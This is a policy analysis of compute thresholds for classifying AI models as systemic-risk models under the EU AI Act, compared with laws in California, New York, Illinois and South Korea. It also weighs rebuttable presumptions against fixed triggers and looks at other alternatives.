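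Hooker pointed out that small models often outperform larger ones, because better data and training techniques can replace compute. She also found no clear scientific reason for 10^25 FLOP, or for the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, and thought any fixed number would soon be out of date. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her work, distinguishes compute from capability and capability from risk. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these distinctions are sound.

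Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what the thresholds were for. A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone looks more closely afterwards. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, answered her in more detail in 2025. They agreed that small models would catch up, but said the Commission could designate those models under Article 51(1)(b) and so didn't need to lower the threshold. They also accepted that the threshold needed a better justification, and proposed setting it to capture roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

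The reply about designation works only if the Commission actually designates models. In effect, Erben and colleagues defend the threshold by relying on a second procedure that is slower and needs much more evidence.

### What has changed since 2023

Developers need less compute every year to reach the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If progress continued at a rate within that range from December 2023 to December 2026, the compute required would fall by a factor of between about 6 and 150.

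| If the required compute halves every | It falls over three years by a factor of | Compute needed to match a December 2023 model of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147 | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 8 months | 23 | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 14 months | 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The table extends an older trend, and the study measured how well models predict text, not what they can do for a user. Erben and colleagues say that testing efficiency gains at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so nobody knows the rate there with much confidence. Even at the slowest rate, a company could now match the models that the legislators had in mind using about a sixth of the threshold compute.

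DeepSeek's R1 is built on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training, the work done on a model after the large pre-training run, took about 20% of R1's compute. That would bring the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting any private synthetic data. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported results comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Epoch AI lists o1 above 10^25 FLOP, although it calls that estimate speculative.

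R1 also undermines part of the 2024 defence. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they considered relevant. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have foreseen the shift. Small amounts of extra training can matter too. They describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after additional training that took about 2% of its original compute. This was one narrow test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

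Epoch AI found in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. It attributed this to OpenAI's decision to put more reinforcement learning into a smaller model, and expected later models to use more compute again. The finding shows that ranking one company's models by compute can fail to rank them by capability, but not that compute has stopped mattering. Both models probably exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so this probably makes no difference there. A higher threshold could include GPT-4.5 but exclude the more capable GPT-5.

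The threshold also leaves out compute spent when a model is used. A model with 60 billion active parameters uses about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 99,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute stays the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. However, an older model such as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute, whereas some newer systems kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

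Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because customers apply these techniques later. That is reasonable when a customer runs a model a thousand times and picks the best result, but less convincing when a provider trains its model to reason at length and sells it for that purpose. Counting such use toward the threshold would be difficult, however, because the same model could then exceed it for one customer but not another.

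### Too many models and too few

The main evidence that the threshold catches too many models is that it still covers older ones and that computation is getting cheaper. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold. Newer models have long surpassed it, but the presumption still applies. Erben and colleagues think the 10^25 threshold captures previous-generation models that probably don't pose systemic risks. They also cite an estimate that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year. On that trend, a training run that cost EUR 30 million in December 2023 would cost about EUR 12 million three years later, so the threshold increasingly covers companies that the legislators meant to spare.

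R1, the efficiency estimates, the gains from longer reasoning and distillation all show that the threshold misses capable models. They don't by themselves show that it misses dangerous ones, because a high score in mathematics is not evidence that a model helps people build weapons. The best argument that it misses dangerous models concerns specialised skills, as with the protein model ESM3, and is based on what the model could do rather than on recorded harm.

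Which error matters more depends on the threshold's purpose. If the Commission wants to catch every model that reaches a fixed level of ability, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. On the table's central estimate, that would now mean a threshold of about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it wants to examine the most advanced models of the day, it should raise the threshold as they grow. Erben and colleagues describe training compute growing by a factor of four to five a year, which over three years would raise a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to between roughly 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27, more than a thousand times the lower figure.

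The Act favours the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The argument for the first aim is that a model able to help with a cyberattack doesn't become harmless when a competitor releases a better one. Society may adapt, for example by using newer models for defence, but adapting takes time and depends on the danger.

### Who can change the number

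Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". This is a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to track what models can do, while more efficient hardware brings more companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

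Under Article 97, a delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority. A few governments can therefore put pressure on the Commission, but they can't block the act or make the change themselves.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who has since joined the scientific panel, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to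 simplify EU digital law.

In February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This is awkward because the case for a higher threshold depends on the Commission using those criteria to find models the threshold misses.

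The Commission can review the threshold without changing it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not promised one. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold since the July 2026 consolidation, so providers should plan on 10^25 FLOP.

### The alternatives

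Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly to keep the number of models small enough for the Commission to examine properly. This is the simplest change, but the new threshold would also need updating. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and allowing for a doubling of compute between reviews. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster but would give companies less certainty.

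A relative threshold, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, would update automatically. But companies can influence it by choosing when to disclose their compute, and they can't plan if they don't know a competitor's figure. The threshold can also jump. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, every model between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 would fall out of the class on the same day without having changed. Basing the threshold on the trend across several leading models would make these jumps smaller.

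Other measures have been less popular because they are harder to apply. A threshold based on training cost needs a rule on whether to include salaries and experiments. Estimates of the cost of training with 10^25 FLOP already range from the USD 7 million that Erben and colleagues cite to the Commission's tens of millions of euros. "Effective compute" multiplies a model's compute by the efficiency of its training methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but nobody can measure the efficiency factor well. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, which a provider usually doesn't know before release.

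Capability benchmarks measure what the law is actually about. The Joint Research Centre's external experts have worked on two stages of this. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, deal with whether a model is general-purpose at all. A paper with nearly the same title, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes scoring models in four areas:

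- attention and search;
- understanding and composing language;
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The first stage could replace the 10^23 FLOP criterion with a measure of generality that rates how demanding each task is and combines the results into one score. But a model can be very general without being among the best. The second stage could use the benchmark method proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues, who want a group of experts from several disciplines to oversee the choice of tests. Vanschoren would add a second trigger based on safety benchmarks in fields such as cyber offence and chemical or biological weapons.

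Four invented models show how the options differ. The second and third come from the earlier examples on rebuttal and designation. The scores are averages across the same three tests.

| Model | Training compute | Average score | Dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 83% | Among the best at several |
| Trailing model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 45% | Unremarkable |
| Efficient model | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 81% | Close to the best |
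| Hacking model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% | Equals the best at cyberattacks |

Suppose the benchmark test covers any model whose average score is within 10 points of the highest. The mixed test would cover those models, plus any that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or that match the best models at a dangerous skill.

| Test | Leading | Trailing | Efficient | Hacking | When the result is known |
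|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, as now | Yes | Yes | No | No | Before training |
| 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No | Before training |
| One tenth of the largest run, here 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No | Before training, if the company knows the largest run |
| Capability benchmarks | Yes | No | Yes | No | After training |
| Mix of compute, capability and safety tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Before training for the leading model, afterwards for the others |

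Raising the threshold would improve the test by no longer covering the trailing model, but it would not address the two models that should worry the Commission more. It could also exclude a model that the current threshold covers. For example, a company that trained one of the best models with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission now, but not under a threshold of 10^26.

The mixed test gives the most sensible results in this example, but it requires someone to test every plausible model, including those whose providers would prefer a low score. The Commission could limit the work by testing only models above, for example, 10^24 FLOP, although efficiency gains would make that limit less useful too. None of the five tests catches the popular model from the section on designation, which has 30 million users and mediocre scores.

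The best arrangement would probably keep 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for notification and use capability tests to decide which providers owe the heavier duties. This is close to the filter Heim and Koessler proposed, and it would preserve the early warning that benchmarks can't give. The Commission may not be able to introduce it alone. It could raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP or add a capability test by delegated act, but Articles 51 and 52 use the same condition for notification and classification, and separating the two would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

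## Should a compute trigger be rebuttable or fixed?

Legislators can attach duties to a compute threshold in two ways. Under a rebuttable presumption, like the one in the AI Act, a model above the threshold belongs to the stricter class unless its provider persuades the authority otherwise. Under a fixed threshold, every model above it belongs to the stricter class, even if the developer proves that the model is mediocre or harmless. Either design can include a power to add models below the threshold. The EU has such a power, but the American states and South Korea chose not to adopt one.

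### The American and Korean triggers

The figure of 10^26 operations, which all of these other laws use, goes back to Executive Order 14110. President Biden issued it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which would have covered the protein model ESM3. The later laws kept only the higher figure. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's.

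California came first among the states, with SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish some basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", whose group had more than USD 500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

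SB 53 gives developers no procedure for arguing that a model doesn't belong in the class, and gives no authority the power to add one. In its findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

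New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, the original version covered developers that had spent more than USD 100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones if their compute cost more than USD 5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from USD 10 million to USD 1 million. The amended definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omit the distillation clause, so New York removed its provision for the distillation gap before the law took effect.

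The amended act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but the act doesn't expressly let the office lower the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

Illinois followed in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. A developer may also comply through federal rules that the state agency has recognised as equivalent, but its model stays in the regulated class.

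These definitions are more lenient than the EU's rules towards companies that modify other people's models. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. A start-up that adds 10^24 operations to someone else's model of 2 × 10^26 would probably not be a frontier developer, even though the finished model exceeds the threshold.

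South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), Article 32 of the act and Article 24 of its decree cover AI that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Its provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases.

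The extra conditions give a Korean provider grounds to argue that its AI isn't covered, although the law firm's summary doesn't mention a procedure for doing so or say who has to prove what. It is uncertain how much the conditions add. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told the ministry in an August 2026 filing that all three conditions must be met, but the next page of the filing describes AI above the compute threshold as covered. If the ministry adopts the second reading, South Korea's compute trigger is fixed too.

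The conditions only narrow the class, so the ministry can't use them to cover a model below 10^26 FLOP. Under the September 2025 draft of the decree, the minister would have set further criteria that a model had to meet on top of the compute figure, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the government narrowed the law to as few companies as possible.

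| Law | Compute | Company test | Way out | Power to add models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Rebuttal, or reassessment after a designation | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above USD 500 million for the heavier duties | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same | None, apart from the exemption for academic research | None |
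| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The same | None | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | None | The provider can dispute the other two conditions | None |

A newer US federal executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models without a compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

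### The EU's own fixed line

The EU used both designs for online platforms in 2022. The Digital Markets Act lets a company rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks to society, allows no rebuttal, so the Commission designates any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A platform loses the designation only after staying below that number for a full year.

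Companies can still dispute a fixed threshold, and two large ones went to court over the one in the DSA. One of them, Zalando, is a fashion retailer that sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' offers make its website a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the outside sellers' share of sales. The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025, holding that it could count all the visitors because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen outside sellers' offers.

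Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops don't create the kind of risk the DSA is meant to address and that covering them breached its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. In November 2025 the General Court held that the legislators had wide discretion and could reasonably assume that a marketplace above the threshold might pose systemic risks, for example by spreading offers of illegal products. The court found that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but that the interference was justified. Both companies announced appeals.

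A fixed threshold shifts litigation from how dangerous a service is to how to count its users, or to whether the law is valid at all. A compute threshold would invite the same kind of dispute. After the Zalando judgment, a provider whose records don't separate failed experiments from rejected training samples might have to count all of its compute.

If the Amazon judgment stands, EU law probably didn't require the legislators to give AI providers a chance to rebut, because a fixed threshold can be proportionate even if it covers some harmless companies. The argument for a fixed threshold is weaker for compute than for user numbers, though, because a website with 45 million visitors does reach that many people, while a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may have produced a poor model.

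These cases were also slow. The Commission designated both companies in April 2023, so Zalando waited 28 months for a judgment and Amazon almost 31. The ByteDance case, which concerned a rebuttal, took eight months under an expedited procedure. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that a fixed threshold gets companies a final answer sooner.

### Three models under each law

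Suppose three companies, each with USD 2 billion in annual revenue, offer their models in all of these places. The first model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is well behind the best models. The second took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and nearly matches the best models. The third took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and is a leading model.

| Law | Weak model, 3 × 10^25 | Strong model, 8 × 10^24 | Frontier model, 3 × 10^26 |
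|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, with a fair chance of a successful rebuttal | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Covered, with almost no chance of a rebuttal |
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| New York, from 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Heavier duties, including audits from 2028 |
| South Korea | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it meets the other two conditions |
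| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Not covered | Not covered | Duty to report |

Every law reaches the frontier model. Only the EU catches the weak one, and only the EU could catch the strong one.

The result for the frontier model depends on its developer's revenue. If the developer earned USD 50 million instead of USD 2 billion, it would have only the basic duties in the three states. It also wouldn't face civil penalties for breaching them, because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A research company with billions in investment but no product on sale could be in this position even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

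### Errors, costs and incentives

A rebuttable presumption can only reduce the number of models that a law wrongly includes, compared with a fixed trigger at the same threshold. The American state laws wrongly include few models now, even without rebuttal, because their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 today, but Epoch AI projects many more by 2030, a large share of them well behind the best. The states' revenue test will filter some of them out, but because it selects by company revenue, it will keep mediocre models from high-revenue companies and exempt excellent models from low-revenue companies from the heavier duties.

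A company wrongly covered by a US state law loses some time and money, but it would lose much more under a law with a low threshold, heavy duties and large fines. The states' duties are lighter than the EU's. Developers mostly have to publish documents and report incidents, and Illinois adds an audit. A large developer risks up to USD 1 million per violation in California, while a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion risks up to EUR 600 million in the EU. The case for allowing rebuttal is therefore stronger in the EU than in California.

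Allowing rebuttal doesn't extend a law to the models it misses. The strong model falls outside the state laws because their compute threshold is high and they include no power to add models below it. Letting developers of larger models argue that theirs should be exempt wouldn't change that.

A fixed threshold is more predictable than a rebuttable one. California's Department of Technology must consider three questions before it recommends a new definition: whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute figure does fairly well on the first two and less well on the third. A rebuttal does badly on all three because it depends on forecasts, competitors' results and officials' judgement. In the EU, however, the uncertainty is mostly a problem for providers with strong models just below the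 threshold, who can't be sure that they will stay exempt. A provider above 10^25 knows that the duties apply unless the Commission tells it otherwise, so it can plan for them.

The review also takes staff time. If 20 providers a year file rebuttals, and each rebuttal occupies three officials for nine weeks, the Commission would need 540 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time officials. That number is manageable, but these officials would need the same skills as the people who test the most dangerous models.

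Whether the review is worth its cost depends on more than staffing. A filed rebuttal brings a net benefit on average if

p × B > R + q × H

where

- p is the chance that the Commission rightly accepts it;
- B is the cost of the duties that the provider then avoids;
- R is what both sides spend on the procedure;
- q is the chance that the Commission wrongly releases a dangerous model;
- H is the expected harm from freeing such a model from the duties.

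With invented values of 50% for p, EUR 10 million for B and EUR 1 million for R, EUR 4 million is left to set against the risk of a mistake. If q is 2%, the procedure is worthwhile as long as H is below EUR 200 million. H would reach that level if dropping the duties raised the chance of a EUR 10 billion disaster by two percentage points. People who think the duties make disasters much less likely will want a fixed line, while those who think the duties mostly produce paperwork will want a generous rebuttal. Nobody has measured q or H, so much of the disagreement is about how much good the duties are expected to do.

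Developers also have an incentive to stop just below any threshold. Suppose a large company plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Cutting it by 5% would avoid the duties in all three states and barely weaken the model. In the EU, a company that cuts a run from 1.05 × 10^25 to just below 10^25 gains less, because the Commission can designate the model if it turns out to be strong. The provider of a strong model still gains a delay, because its duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation, which may be months after release. The provider of a weak model avoids the duties, but that model doesn't belong in the class anyway. This behaviour is predicted from incentives, and there appears to be no public case of a developer that chose the size of a run to avoid a threshold.

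Companies can lobby under either design. With a fixed threshold, they lobby over the number and the definitions, mostly in public. The Business Software Alliance, for instance, asked the Korean ministry to postpone its rules on applying Article 32 until a working group set up in March 2026 has finished reviewing the act. The association expects that group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion. It also wants the ministry to define which compute contributes "substantially" to a model's performance, because the draft lets companies leave out the rest. With a rebuttable presumption, companies can also press for a favourable decision on their own model. This is hard to detect in the EU because the Commission doesn't have to publish its decision to accept a rebuttal.

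### The arguments for each design

The law professor Louis Kaplow made the classic economic case for fixed rules in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes legislators more work to write, but everyone can then apply it easily. A vague standard leaves the work to whoever decides each case. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the effort when the same question comes up often, and that standards are better when cases are rare and varied.

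His argument partly supports each option for AI models. Few enough models are above 10^25 FLOP that the Commission can still look at each one, which favours allowing rebuttal. If the number grows into the hundreds, applying a fixed rule would take less work than reviewing each model. But the same growth would also bring in models far behind the best, and a fixed line at 10^25 would then misclassify most of the models above it. A fixed line is therefore easier to defend if someone keeps raising it.

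California considered letting developers claim an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, but rejected the idea. In 2024, an early version of SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, gave developers a "limited duty exemption" if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had such capabilities. In its analysis of the bill, an Assembly committee proposed deleting the exemption, among several amendments to "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The committee also wanted to let a new state body update the definition of covered models from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still doesn't cover such models, and it lets the state's experts recommend a new definition but not adopt one.

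The committee's proposal gives only limited support to a fixed line. Under SB 1047, developers would have decided for themselves whether their models qualified, whereas in the EU the Commission decides. The risk of self-interested judgement is greater under SB 1047, but it remains in the EU because the Commission relies on test results and forecasts from the company that wants its model out of the class.

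The best case for letting providers rebut the trigger follows from Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a first filter. On this view, imposing heavy duties at a fixed threshold treats a warning sign as proof. Hacker and colleagues' reading of systemic risk adds a legal argument: if high capabilities aren't enough to meet the definition, a provider must be able to show that its model doesn't meet the rest of it. Yoshua Bengio also supports a rebuttal mechanism, which shows that someone can favour one and still take the risks seriously.

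Legislators can change the threshold, as opponents of rebuttal usually suggest, to fix errors that affect many models, such as an outdated number, but this doesn't help one company whose training run was unusually inefficient. The Commission keeps a provider's duties in force while it reviews a rebuttal, so companies can't delay those duties by flooding the regulator with weak cases, as some opponents fear.

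Some critics reject both designs. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls South Korea's compute threshold blunt and argues for oversight based on performance. This is a good argument for using test results to decide which duties a model needs, but not for abolishing the threshold, because test results come too late to give the regulator an early warning.

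### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose applying the trigger to companies instead of models. Regulation would cover the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. They argue that the compute used for a single model is becoming a poorer guide to risk, and point out that many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models and how it uses them internally.

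Their proposal would avoid several of the AI Act's problems with counting compute. A company's yearly spending includes its failed experiments, its synthetic data and the large parent model behind a small distilled one, so nobody would have to decide which model each of these belongs to, or whether a reasoning version is a new model. A start-up would also know from its budget that it is below the threshold.

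The main weakness of a spending test is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model. A test set for the largest companies would miss a developer with a yearly budget of EUR 30 million, even if it trained the strong model in the table. Cheaper training makes this more likely every year. A company could also avoid the test by spreading its work across subsidiaries or partners. The state laws address subsidiaries by counting the whole group's revenue, but independent partners are harder to cover. A spending test also needs a definition of AI research, or it might cover a large retailer that spends heavily on product recommendations.

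The three American states combine both ideas, using compute to define the model and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Revenue is a worse measure of a company for this purpose than compute spending, because a developer can spend billions on training before it sells anything. New York's original test of USD 100 million in compute spending was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, and the amendment moved the law away from it. The Commission couldn't adopt a company-based test on its own, because Article 51 classifies models, not companies. It could still get some of the benefit from the Code of Practice, under which a signatory writes a single safety framework for the whole company.

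### How rebuttable is the EU's presumption?

The EU's compute trigger is formally a rebuttable presumption, but it works as a fixed threshold for frontier models because a provider can't plausibly deny such a model's capabilities and the Commission won't consider its safeguards. Legislators intended this, and a law that exempted such a model would have failed.

The weak model is a better test of how a rebuttable trigger differs from a fixed one. Its provider has to file before training and meet the obligations while it waits for a decision, which has no deadline. The provider should therefore budget for compliance, just as it would in California after crossing 10^26 operations.

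Even so, the option to rebut helps this provider. Under a fixed line at 10^25, its model would stay in the class permanently, whereas quick acceptance of a rebuttal could spare the provider all the duties. The word "exceptionally" is also less restrictive than it seems, since the Digital Markets Act uses it too and the Commission still accepted several rebuttals under that Act.

The power to add models is harder to assess, because there is no public sign that the Commission has used it. If it never does, the strong model is no better supervised in the EU than in Illinois, apart from any effect that the threat of designation has on its provider. The rebuttal is also hard to assess, because the Commission hasn't announced that it has accepted one. Based on public information, the EU's system currently looks like a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission may or may not be using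 these two powers to correct it.

The Commission will probably have to make its position on rebuttals clear as more ordinary models cross the threshold. If it rejects rebuttals because the models perform as expected for their compute, the presumption will be fixed in practice. If it routinely accepts them, 10^25 FLOP will become a notification threshold, and the rebuttal will decide which models carry the heavier duties. The EU would then have something close to the filter that Heim and Koessler wanted, except that each provider would have to apply for its own exemption.
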